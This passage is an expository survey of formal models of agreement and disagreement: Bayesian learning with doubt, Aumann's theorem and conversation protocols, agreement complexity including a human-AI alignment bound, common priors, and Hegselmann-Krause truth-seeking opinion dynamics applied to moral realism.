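People can disagree in this way without completely reversing each other's reading. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that Bayesians who see the same public signals can disagree persistently and polarize if they are uncertain, and disagree, about how biased the signals are. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that when there are several issues, public signals can drive Bayesians towards opposite extremes on every issue while making each person's views across issues more consistent. A population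 can therefore look divided along a single spectrum without any persuasion bias, although Danenberg also rules out some stronger forms of divergence.

### How a small doubt can prevent agreement

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that even tiny doubts about what evidence means can prevent agreement. They start from a standard model with two states, A and B, and a signal that is either a or b. Suppose everyone knows that a appears 70% of the time in state A and 30% in state B. The long-run share of a then reveals the state, so everyone eventually agrees.

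Under the standard model, if 60% of a million signals were a, a Bayesian with these beliefs would be certain of state A. She would attribute the shortfall from the expected 70% to chance, though her own model makes such a share practically impossible. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people would be more likely to doubt the model. Their example is a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. She might promote a candidate with three papers in it, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would doubt what she had heard.

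For example, suppose Ana is about 99% sure that the signal is right between 69.5% and 70.5% of the time, and Ben is about 99% sure that it is right between 71.5% and 72.5% of the time. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all levels of accuracy from 0 to 100%. Both start at 1/2 on state A, and 70% of the signals are a. Ana considers this share about 9,900 times as likely in state A as in state B, so she ends at 0.9999. Ben expected a different share in either state, so he considers 70% equally likely in both and stays at 1/2. If the share had been 72%, Ben would have ended at 0.9999 and Ana would have stayed at 1/2.

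So before seeing any signals, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other won't. Their priors satisfy absolute continuity, and they will end up agreeing on how often *a* appears.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every standard model has this weakness. However small the doubt is, it can take a form that leaves both people almost certain of a lasting disagreement, and the disagreement doesn't shrink with the doubt. Individual learning is much more robust, because any sufficiently small doubt, whatever its form, leaves each person nearly certain of learning the truth. Agreement also requires each person to be confident that the other will learn it, and even a very small doubt can destroy that confidence.

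How much this matters depends on the form of the doubt. In the example, Ana's probability drops abruptly at the edges of a narrow range. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider doubts that fade smoothly around each person's best guess of the signal's accuracy, p₁ for one and p₂ for the other. If the doubts follow a normal distribution, lasting disagreement vanishes as they shrink. If they fade more slowly, in proportion to some power −α of the distance from the best guess, disagreement survives. When both people start at 1/2, each expects it to be about

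x^(−α) / (x^(−α) + y^(−α)),

where x = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and y is the difference between p₁ and p₂. With α = 2, best guesses of 0.6 and 0.9 leave a gap of about 0.26, but guesses of 0.70 and 0.72 leave a gap of only 0.002. For smooth doubts like these, a large lasting disagreement requires a substantial difference in how people read the evidence from the start.

The disagreement may also take a very long time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any length of time, if the doubts are small enough, the two people will come to agree closely and then stay close for at least that long. Someone who watched them for a century might therefore see only agreement.

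### Certainty by one's own lights

The theorem's "with probability 1" refers to the agents' own probabilities. As *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) puts it, on the Bayesian interpretation one forecaster believes that the two forecasts will converge. This belief does not guarantee that they actually will.

If the coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.6, the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.6, an event to which Ana and Ben both gave probability zero. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover this coin, and QuantEcon needs another result to show that their forecasts still merge with each other. Their forecasts for the next toss approach 0.6, but their forecasts as a whole never fully merge with those of someone who knows the coin's chance of heads, because that person gives a long-run share of exactly 0.6 probability 1 and they continue to give it zero.

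A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 has the same limitation. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, summarizes it loosely as saying that if any method of estimation converges to the truth, Bayesian estimates do too, except for a set of possible truths with prior probability zero. That is reassuring if the truth really is a random draw from the prior, but if the truth is fixed and someone chose the prior for convenience, the truth could easily be one of the exceptions.

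In some problems the exceptions are hard to dismiss. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, give what they call fairly natural examples. A person estimates a quantity from repeated measurements. She doesn't know how the measurement errors are distributed, so she puts a prior on both the quantity and the error distribution. If she uses the common Dirichlet prior for the error distribution, her estimate can fail to approach the true value, even if her prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that value. That condition is enough for her to reach the truth in the coin example.

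Gordon Belot argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that the agents' certainty is an objection to Bayesianism ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose a Bayesian sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and has to judge whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. The convergence theorems imply that she must be certain she will approach the right answer.

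But if further digits can always persuade her either way, some sequences will keep her opinion from ever settling. One such sequence starts with zeros until she is 90% confident that the digits repeat, then continues without a pattern until she is 90% confident that they don't, and alternates this way forever. In a standard topological sense, most sequences prevent her from converging, yet she must give the set of such sequences a probability of zero. Belot concludes that the theorems "render a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

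One weakness of this argument is that it uses topology to decide which sequences count as most. In the same sense, the share of heads never approaches a limit in most infinite sequences of coin tosses, so by this argument it would be just as arrogant to be certain that a fair coin's share approaches one half. People who find that certainty reasonable have little reason to base their confidence about rational numbers on topology. Whether the problem arises also depends on the question. *Pride and Probability* identifies classes of problems in which Bayesians converge to the truth on most sequences even in the topological sense, but finds that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which they don't.

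*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* replies that the worry largely disappears when we consider a large but finite number of observations. After a million digits, the person can still give some probability to being badly wrong. She is certain only that she will succeed in the infinite limit. This makes her look less arrogant, but it also leaves her with no guarantee at any finite time. She can say only that she will probably be close to the truth, and that probability comes from her own prior.

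In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart defend Belot against a 2018 rejoinder by Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, who they think read conditions into his argument that he doesn't endorse. They build a stronger version by analogy with Bruno de Finetti's argument about countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Under this rule, no one can treat all whole numbers as equally likely, and de Finetti thought rationality shouldn't forbid that. Nielsen and Stewart's version argues that rationality also shouldn't forbid someone to doubt that her opinions will converge to the truth.

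These convergence theorems rely on countable additivity, so a Bayesian who gives it up can have such doubts. The philosopher Adam Elga, and later Nielsen and Stewart, proposed "modest" probabilities of this kind. Gong and colleagues object that these proposals support deceptive probabilities, which converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Someone who wants to act on her eventual opinion is arguably worse off becoming certain of something false than never making up her mind.

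## What is proved about Bayesians who share only their conclusions

People who argue usually say how likely they think something is without sharing all their evidence. By Aumann's theorem, people with the same prior can't have common knowledge of different posteriors, even if neither knows what the other has seen.

### Knowledge and common knowledge

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, numbered 1 to 4. Boxes 1 and 4 are red, and Ana and Ben each want to know how likely the prize is to be in a red box. The host has told Ana whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two, and has told Ben only whether it is in box 4. The prize is in box 1.

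An information partition sorts the possible states into cells. A person knows which cell the true state is in, but not which state in that cell is the true one. Ana's cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, and Ben's are {1,2,3} and {4}. Ana's posterior is 1/2 because one of the two boxes she considers possible is red, and Ben's is 1/3 because one of his three is red.

Aumann used this example, without the boxes, to show that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Ana knows that Ben's posterior is 1/3, because it would be 1/3 whether the prize was in box 1 or box 2. Ben knows that Ana's is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in both of her cells. But Ben can't rule out box 3, and if the prize were there, Ana wouldn't know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. Ben therefore doesn't know that Ana knows his posterior, so his posterior isn't common knowledge.

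To find out what is common knowledge, one starts with the true state and keeps adding every state that either person can't tell apart from one already included, until there are none left to add. Anything that holds in every state of the resulting set, C, is common knowledge. In the example, C contains all four boxes, since Ana can't tell 1 from 2, Ben can't tell either from 3, and Ana can't tell 3 from 4. Koessler (2000) points out in *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* that this definition explains how people could have common knowledge without thinking through an infinite chain of "she knows that he knows".

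### Aumann's proof

The set C is a union of cells of Ana's partition and also a union of cells of Ben's. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for some event A is q₁ and Ben's is q₂.

1. Ana's posterior is q₁ in each of her cells inside C, so for each such cell, P(A and the cell) = q₁ × P(the cell).
2. Adding these equations over all her cells inside C gives P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C), so q₁ = P(A given C).
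3. The same steps for Ben give q₂ = P(A given C), so q₁ = q₂.

The common prior matters because both calculations use the same P. If Ana and Ben had different priors, q₁ would be her prior probability of A given C and q₂ would be his, and the two could differ.

The proof also relies on cells that don't overlap, which assumes that people draw every available conclusion, including those that follow from what they were not told. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) extends the theory to people who make mistakes in processing information and identifies five conditions that are especially important for consensus, such as knowing what one knows.

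### How announcements lead to agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior and finite partitions will eventually agree if they keep telling each other their current posteriors. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different posterior. If Ana speaks first, the conversation about the boxes goes as follows.

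| Announcement | What the speaker would have said otherwise | What becomes common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: 1/2 | Nothing different | Nothing new |
| Ben: 1/3 | 1, if the prize were in box 4 | The prize is not in box 4 |
| Ana: 1/2 | 0, if the prize were in box 3 | The prize is not in box 3 |
| Ben: 1/2 | Nothing different | Nothing new |

Ana says 1/2 twice, but Ben learns something only from the second time. If the prize had been in box 3, Ana would have ruled out box 4 on hearing Ben's 1/3 and switched to 0. She didn't, so Ben can rule out box 3 and move to 1/2. From then on, both repeat 1/2 and learn nothing more.

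The conversation would have been the same if the prize had been in box 2, which isn't red. Ben would then have reasoned correctly and still moved further from the truth, from 1/3 to 1/2.

Silence can be as informative as repetition. In a puzzle that Koessler describes, three children each wear a red hat and can see only the others' hats. A teacher tells them that at least one hat is red, which they can all see, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows the colour of their own. A child who saw two white hats would know that their own was red, so when no one answers the first time, they all learn that at least two hats are red. A child who saw only one red hat would then know that their own was red, so when no one answers the second time, they all learn that all three are. Without the teacher's announcement, none of them could ever work out the colour of their own hat.

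The process always ends because each informative announcement splits at least one of the listener's cells, and a finite partition can be split only finitely many times. Once neither person's announcement splits any cell, each person's posterior is constant throughout C. The posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Agreement can take a long time, though. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that for any number n there are cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) goes further and proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior, unless someone says 0 or 1 and the next speaker doesn't agree. For example, two people could say 1/4 for four turns in total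 and then both switch to 3/4. So two people repeating opposite opinions doesn't prove that either is irrational or that their priors differ, and two people who have agreed for a while may still change their minds.

These conversations can take people outside the range of their starting opinions, which averaging never does. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example in which Abigail and Benjamin wonder whether a coin favours heads or tails. Each has secretly seen one of two flips, possibly the same one. Both saw heads, and both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin realises that she saw heads too, perhaps on the other flip, and moves to about 94%. Abigail ends up at the same figure.

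### Agreement that wastes information

Now suppose the host tells Ben whether the prize is in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered box, so his cells are {1,3} and {2,4}. Ana's are still {1,2} and {3,4}. Each cell contains one red box, so both say 1/2 wherever the prize is. Their posteriors are equal and common knowledge from the start, and Ana and Ben could repeat them forever without learning anything. If Ana instead said "first two" and Ben said "odd", they would both know that the prize is in box 1.

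Koessler uses the term "distributed knowledge" for what a group would know if its members combined everything they know. Aumann's theorem guarantees that people agree on a probability, but that probability may differ from the one their distributed knowledge supports.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that cases like this are rare if the prior probabilities are chosen at random. With probability 1, the first exchange of posteriors then brings both people to the figure they would reach by pooling their information. The LessWrong review explains why with dice. If Alice and Bob each secretly roll a fair die, both put the probability that they rolled the same number at 1/6, whatever they rolled. But if the dice are slightly uneven, with chances running from 16.4% for a one to 17.0% for a six, someone who rolled a six will say 17.0%, and the listener can work out the roll.

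That reassurance depends on people announcing exact figures and on listeners knowing exactly what each figure implies. If the players rounded to the nearest percent, five of the six faces would lead to the same announcement. People who say "about fifty-fifty" are probably more like the players with fair dice than those with uneven dice, so they would do better to describe what they saw.

### How many messages agreement takes

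Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), set out expecting to find that honest people disagree because agreement would take absurdly long conversations. He found that it doesn't have to. Two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their expectations of some quantity between 0 and 1 will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

1 / (δε²)

messages. To be within 0.25 with probability 0.75, they need at most 64 messages, and to be within 0.1 with probability 0.9, at most 1,000. The bound is the same however much each of them knows.

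Suppose Ana announces a, and Ben's expectation then becomes b. Ben now knows a as well as his own evidence, so across all the states in which Ana would have announced a, his expectation averages a. It follows that, averaging over the prior,

average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)².

If a and b differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than δε². So until the two agree, every message raises the average square by more than δε². Expectations lie between 0 and 1, so the average square can't exceed 1, which gives the bound. In the first version of the boxes example, the average squares are 0.25, 0.333, 0.375 and 0.375.

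Aaronson also shows that limiting each message to "high", "medium" or "low" raises the bound by at most a constant factor. Larger groups can agree too, as long as everyone can reach everyone else through a chain of messages.

The proof uses a fact that Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson and that makes the theory testable. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next figure to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Most people in her place would hope to move him only to 10% or 15%. A single conversation can't settle whether people behave as the theory predicts, but if people in Bob's position reliably end up well below those in Alice's, either they don't share a prior or they aren't updating as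 the theory requires.

The probability 1 − δ comes from the shared prior, so strictly the theorem shows only that both people expect to agree. It also doesn't guarantee that their estimates are accurate. Two people who ignored all their evidence and said 1/2 would agree immediately, so Aaronson counts agreement as interesting only if both people try in good faith to reason like Bayesians.

If a state of the world consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, an exact calculation of an expectation has to cover 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Aaronson therefore designed a procedure for people with limited computing power. They must be able to work out the quantity in any given state and draw random states that fit what either person might initially know. They use these samples to estimate their expectations, then add a little noise to their messages to hide the errors, so that no one could tell them from perfect Bayesians.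 The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of facts, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.25, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is already 262,144, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure is not practical.

### Replacing Bayesian rationality with calibration

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) obtains a similar bound from much weaker assumptions. Each day, a doctor and a predictive model have different information about a patient. They exchange predictions until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then observe the patient's outcome. Both must be "conversation calibrated", but they need not share a prior. For instance, on the days when the doctor predicts 0.5 and the model replies with 0.7 in a particular round, the outcomes must average 0.7.

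The proof uses calibration where Aaronson's uses Bayes' rule. On those days, replacing 0.5 with 0.7 reduces the average squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. Every substantial disagreement therefore makes the predictions more accurate, and there is only so much error to remove. Over a long enough run, the two agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of days, and their final predictions have a lower squared error than either's first ones.

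If the two only recommend actions, such as treatments, and count as agreeing when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best, 1/(εδ) rounds are enough. When ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy the calibration conditions, so the classical result is a special case. An efficient method can turn any predictive model into one that satisfies these conditions.

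Calibration requires someone to reveal the outcome each day, which rules out questions whose answers never arrive. Calibrated people can also agree without combining their information. In the second version of the boxes example, both people are perfectly calibrated at 1/2 and agree at once. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) addresses the harder task of combining the parties' information, with protocols in which the amount of communication doesn't grow with the dimension of the data. For agreement on actions, *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that the benefit agreement secures can shrink exponentially as the decision requires more communication.

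### Agreement between people and AI systems

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, applies this kind of analysis to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. People and AI systems have to agree, within ε and with high probability, on the expected value of an objective for each of several tasks. Nayebi drops the common prior, because even two people are unlikely to share one on every task. For one person, one AI system and one task, the number of messages is at most of the order of

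D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the task.

Aaronson's bound does not depend on D, the number of states, which can be very large. A task with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which implies that no protocol can avoid a large amount of communication when there are exponentially many tasks or agents. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, the time needed grows exponentially with the numbers of states, tasks and agents.

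These results give us reason not to expect an AI system to reach agreement with people on everything, though Nayebi identifies conditions that make the problem easier, such as tasks with fewer states. The results are less relevant to conflicts of values, because the person and the AI system are estimating the same objective and differ only in what they expect its value to be. If they wanted different things, they could agree perfectly on that estimate and still disagree about what to do.

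### Whether rational people must have the same prior

Aumann traced the common-prior assumption to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. In 1976 Aumann was cautious about the assumption, noting that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. This might count against Harsanyi's view, but systematic biases in reasoning could also explain it.

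He later argued that common priors follow from common knowledge of rationality. The economists Stephen Morris, in 1995, and Faruk Gul, in 1998, did not accept that rationality requires common priors. Morris's central point is that Bayesian rationality constrains each person separately. It requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other and to change by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't require them to match anyone else's, just as it doesn't require people to have the same tastes. Gul questioned what the assumption of common priors means when there was never a time when people had their priors and no information.

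If Morris and Gul are right, lasting disagreement can be rational. Suppose Ana and Ben both know that a prize is in box 1 or box 2. Ana's prior probability for box 1 is 1/2, and Ben's is 2/3. They can tell each other these numbers forever and still disagree, even with complete common knowledge and no private information left to share. Only further evidence about the boxes could lead them to agree.

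Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, replied with a new argument for common priors. He asks what people should believe about how they came to have their priors. He imagines an earlier version of each person, who doesn't yet know which priors everyone will get and who has a "pre-prior" covering both the world and the assignment of priors. His pre-rationality condition is that a person's prior should equal her pre-prior updated on the assignment that actually occurred:

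qᵢ(E given that the priors are p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

Suppose two astronomers have seen the same data, but one has a prior of 0.8 that the universe is infinite and the other has a prior of 0.2. Pre-rationality requires the first astronomer to think that if their priors had been swapped, the probability of an infinite universe would have been 0.2. If she considers both assignments equally likely, she must believe that she was four times as likely to get the prior of 0.8 if the universe is infinite as if it is finite. The second astronomer must believe something similar about himself. But genes and upbringing don't depend on the size of the universe. If the astronomers accept that their priors came from such sources, they can't keep different priors and still be pre-rational.

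The argument is only as strong as the pre-rationality condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's paper "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration. Gul's worry applies here too, since nobody was ever in the position of the imagined earlier self. Hanson supports the condition with the example of someone who is convinced that fleas sing and then learns that an experimenter altered her brain to make her think so. It would seem irrational for her to keep the belief, even though she has learned nothing new about fleas.

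That example gives people a reason to distrust priors they know to be arbitrary, but no reason to adopt any particular priors instead. Two people could both give up their old priors and choose different new ones. Hanson also allows pre-priors to differ, so people who disagree about where their priors came from can rationally keep disagreeing about everything else. He shows that people who rationally keep disagreeing in this way must also disagree about the origins of their priors, and that second disagreement is often hard to defend.

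In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen applied the theory to ordinary arguments. In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, they explain that merely knowing someone's opinion "provides a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If both people wanted only the truth and shared a prior, that summary would remove any disagreement due to different information. Cowen and Hanson suggest that people keep disagreeing because each assumes in their prior that they reason better than others do. They conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, because people object to such self-favouring priors in others.

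"Dishonest" is a strong word for this. Someone who overrates her own judgment may be sincere, and may have good evidence that she is better informed than the person she is arguing with. The charge is most convincing when two people have similar training and track records, and each still expects the other to be wrong. It also applies only to questions of fact. Taylor and Bosworth (2020) note in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically* that good Bayesians who agree on all the facts can still disagree about politics.

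## Simulations in which the truth attracts part of the group

Plain averaging keeps a group within the range of its starting opinions, even if the truth lies outside it. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, changed this by adding a pull towards the truth to their bounded-confidence model:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢh + (1 − aᵢ) × (the average of all opinions within ε of xᵢ(t)).

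Here h is the true answer and aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is agent i's truth attraction. Agents with a positive aᵢ are truth seekers, while the rest have aᵢ = 0 and respond only to other agents' opinions.

Seekers don't know what h is. The extra term represents the experiments, observations or reasoning that move them towards it. The confidence bound doesn't apply to this term, so the truth still attracts a seeker from 0.6 away even if she ignores any opinion more than 0.05 from her own. A lone seeker with a = 0.1 closes a tenth of her remaining distance to the truth each round, so after 22 rounds less than 10% of the original distance remains.

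### If everyone seeks the truth

Hegselmann and Krause's Funnel theorem shows that if everyone in a group is a seeker, they all approach the truth, however weak their attraction to it. Let D be the largest initial distance between anyone's opinion and the truth, and let a be the smallest attraction in the group. An average of opinions within D of the truth is also within D of it, so nobody is further away than (1 − a)D after one round, (1 − a)²D after two, and so on.

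The argument doesn't depend on who listens to whom, so neither insular networks nor narrow confidence bounds can prevent this result. Such a group settles and agrees on the truth, wherever it starts. But the attraction must not fade too quickly. If a lone seeker's attraction were 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, she would never cover more than half the distance to the truth.

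*Do computer simulations support the Argument from Disagreement?* (Vallinder and Olsson 2013) describes two of the 2006 simulations, each with 100 people, random starting opinions, a truth at 0.25 and a bound of 0.05. Without attraction to the truth, the group split into lasting camps. With a = 0.1 for everyone, camps formed at first, then gradually moved towards the truth and one another.

### Seekers whom other people distract

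After many simulations, Hegselmann and Krause conjectured that all seekers reach the truth even if some people in the group aren't seekers. Kurz and Rambau (2018) proved this in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* for any finite group in which everyone has the same confidence bound and gives at least some minimum weight to each opinion within that bound.

A seeker can get close to the truth and then move away from it before returning. Suppose the truth and the bound are both 0.2. A seeker with a = 0.1 starts at 0.4, and a man who isn't a seeker starts at 0.01. At first their opinions are too far apart to influence each other, and by round 29 she is within 0.01 of the truth. But that also puts her within range of him, and in the next round averaging lowers her opinion to about 0.119. She doesn't get back within 0.01 of the truth until round 71, by which time he is almost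 as close.

If he had started at 0.000001, they would not have made contact until round 116. Starting him even closer to 0 can delay the interruption by any number of rounds, so no time limit based only on the group's size, bound and weights holds for every starting position. Kurz and Rambau prove that the seekers' convergence is interrupted in this way at most once.

The proof tracks the range of opinions among people linked to the seekers through chains of people who can hear one another. This range never widens. Anyone who pulls a seeker away from the truth also hears that seeker, who pulls them towards it. Eventually these people either join the seekers or lose contact with them.

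This result holds only if listening is mutual. If a truth seeker listens to a man who never changes his mind and whose opinion is 0.1 from the truth, she settles about 0.082 from the truth. Kurz and Rambau left open whether their result extends to opinions on several issues at once.

### When the others come along

Hegselmann and Krause also proved, in their "Leading the pack" theorem, that even a single truth seeker can bring everyone to the truth under certain conditions. The main condition is that nobody who lacks the attraction to the truth ends up out of everyone else's range.

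With their original fixed trust matrix, the trustees never lose contact with one another. If only Ana is a seeker, with a = 0.1, and the truth is 0.6, all three end at 0.6. Mathematically, the truth is equivalent to a fully stubborn fourth trustee whom only Ana hears. The trustees' distance from 0.6 eventually halves about every 29 rounds.

When everyone in a group of n people can hear everyone else and k of them are seekers with the same attraction a, the distance between the group's mean and the truth shrinks by a fraction ak/n each round. With a = 0.1, 50 seekers in a group of 100 close 5% of the remaining distance per round. A single seeker closes 0.1%, so halving the distance takes about 700 rounds. As long as people stay in contact, the number of seekers affects only how quickly the group reaches the truth.

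A confidence bound can break that contact. Suppose two people are at 0.1 and two are at 0.7, everyone has a bound of 0.22, and the only seeker is one of the two at 0.1.

| Truth | Seeker's attraction | Seeker | Her partner | Upper pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Approaches 0.4 | Approaches 0.4 | Stays at 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Approaches 0.5 | Approaches 0.5 | Approaches 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Approaches 0.5 | Stays at 0.1 | Approaches 0.5 |

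The upper pair reaches the truth only if the seeker comes within 0.22 of 0.7, which happens when the truth is 0.5 but not when it is 0.4. With an attraction of 0.6, she moves 0.24 in the first round, and her partner stops taking her opinion into account. More generally, if people start together at a distance D from the truth, the seekers leave the others behind when aD is greater than ε. A group can therefore do worse if its seekers are better at finding the truth. Contact is also harder to keep when the truth is near one end of the scale, because people can start up to 1 away from it, rather than up to 0.5 when it is in the middle.

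Vallinder and Olsson describe another of the 2006 simulations, in which half the people were seekers weakly attracted to the truth and the bound was large enough for the others to follow them. After some early clustering, the whole group reached a consensus at least fairly close to the truth.

### Noisy evidence

Real evidence rarely points exactly at the truth. Igor Douven, partly with Alexander Riegler, simulated seekers whose evidence was off by a random amount each round. Groups that gave more weight to one another's opinions and had wider bounds ended closer to the truth on average, but groups whose members relied less on one another got moderately close sooner.

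This is because a stronger attraction also makes opinions noisier. A lone seeker's long-run error variance is a/(2 − a) times the variance of a single piece of evidence. Suppose the error in each piece is equally likely to take any value between −0.2 and 0.2. With a = 0.5, a lone seeker halves her starting distance in one round, but her typical long-run error is about 0.067. With a = 0.1, halving the distance takes seven rounds, but her typical error falls to about 0.026. If 25 people with a = 0.1 also average their opinions, each person's typical error falls to about 0.012, provided their errors are independent.

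Douven and Riegler also gave some people's opinions more weight than others', which made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. In *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III*, Riegler and Douven (2009) replaced the single number with a theory made up of logically connected beliefs and found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

Whether communication helps depends on what people exchange. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad 2025) simulates groups of ten people who gather evidence on a yes-or-no question for 100 rounds. When people interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing it directly worked best, followed by averaging beliefs. When people reported only which answer they believed, and listeners treated every report as new evidence, they generally did worse than people who didn't communicate.

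### Could the truth be a moral truth?

Moral realism is the view that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks. In *A computer simulation of the argument from disagreement*, Gustafsson and Peterson (2010) interpreted h as such an answer. Opinions ranged from 0 (complete condemnation of a practice such as abortion) to 1 (the highest praise). They used the model to test an argument, best known from J. L. Mackie, that widespread moral disagreement is evidence against objective moral facts that influence our opinions.

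The simulations ran for 1,000 rounds with 50 people and a bound of 0.1. In the version with a weak moral fact, each person gave a weight of 200 to her own previous opinion, 1 to the average of her peers' opinions and 1 to the moral fact. Five authorities, such as political parties or influential books, each had a weight of 3 for a limited period. There were also sudden political shifts, and when people died, successors with somewhat different views replaced them.

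Gustafsson and Peterson found that disagreement lasted when their simulation had no moral fact, but that the group approached consensus when it had one, even after they raised the number of authorities to 50. They report that the outcome changed little in 10,000 further runs with settings up to 50% higher or lower. They conclude that if there are moral facts about abortion, those facts have had no significant influence on our opinions.

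The group's approach to consensus isn't surprising, given the Funnel theorem. The argument depends on how long a round lasts. With these weights, the pull of the moral fact alone would shrink a disagreement by one part in 202 each round and halve it in about 140 rounds. Gustafsson and Peterson allow a round to last up to a year, to be cautious. They also say that people have freely debated abortion for at least a century. If a round is a year, a weak moral fact would leave plenty of disagreement after a century. The argument is much stronger if people reconsider every month, since the disagreement would then halve in about 12 years.

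Gustafsson and Peterson also found that permanent false authorities can keep a group divided even when there is a moral fact. They considered most of these simulations unrealistic because opinions gathered around the authorities and stopped moving. But they accepted that a realist might defend a version with weaker authorities.

Vallinder and Olsson tested the argument in a different model, Laputa, in which people assign a probability to a yes-or-no claim and learn how far to trust one another. When people's own inquiries were right 75% of the time, societies typically ended with roughly 70% believing the truth and 30% believing the opposite. When their inquiries were no better than chance, the split averaged 50–50 across 100,000 societies. But reliable people also split 50–50 if they began by distrusting one another so much that they took each other's arguments as evidence for the opposite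 conclusion.

Vallinder and Olsson suggest that most deep moral conflicts are closer to a 70–30 split, which would favour realism. This is weak evidence, since individual societies with no access to the truth can also end up with lopsided majorities. But Vallinder and Olsson's results do show that Gustafsson and Peterson's conclusion depends on the choice of model.

In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) reaches the same anti-realist conclusion from opposite premises. He argues that if realism were true, we should expect a lot of moral disagreement, but we find little. The amount of disagreement a realist should expect depends on the strength of the attraction, the noise and the confidence bounds. In these simulations, none of those values is estimated from people's actual moral opinions.

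### What could attract people to a moral truth

If people are guessing the weight of an ox, the attraction could come from inspecting the ox. For a moral question, it would have to come from something like intuition, argument or experience, and that source would have to move people towards h, on average, whatever view they currently held.

An intuition could do this only if it contained information about h that the person's current opinion lacked. If her intuition just matches what she already thinks, her a is zero. If it comes from what her parents taught her, it works more like an anchor.

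Argument could draw people toward the truth if sound arguments tended to persuade them more than unsound ones. Persuasion alone isn't enough, since a good speaker can move an audience toward the truth or away from it. People may also disagree about what makes an argument sound. De Langhe (2013) extended the model to people who process the same evidence in different ways, and found that consensus is then a less reliable guide to the truth and that splitting the difference is no longer the best strategy.

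Experience often changes moral opinions. Someone who favoured long sentences for petty theft might change her mind after visiting a prison. If most visitors changed their minds the same way, a realist could say they had seen something true about punishment. An anti-realist could say that prisons make most people feel sympathy, and both would predict the same opinions.

Some anti-realists deny that there is any h for opinions to approach. Others could accept h for the sake of argument but deny that anything draws people towards it. Even realists don't have to accept that a is positive. *Evolution and Moral Disagreement* (Klenk 2018) defines moral objectivism partly by the claim that some moral truths are causally independent of human attitudes, which leaves open whether attitudes depend on those truths. Enoch defends realism in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism* but is agnostic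 about whether moral facts have causal effects. Hegselmann and Krause's model assumes the disputed attraction, so it can't provide evidence that real moral deliberation would find the truth.

### When the attraction is biased

In Kurz and Rambau's proof, h is just a constant, so the proof still holds if every seeker is attracted to h + b, where b is a shared bias, perhaps because evolution gave everyone the same partiality towards their own kin. If h is 0.5 and b is 0.2, all seekers approach 0.7. As with plain averaging, neither more discussion nor more people would correct the shared bias.

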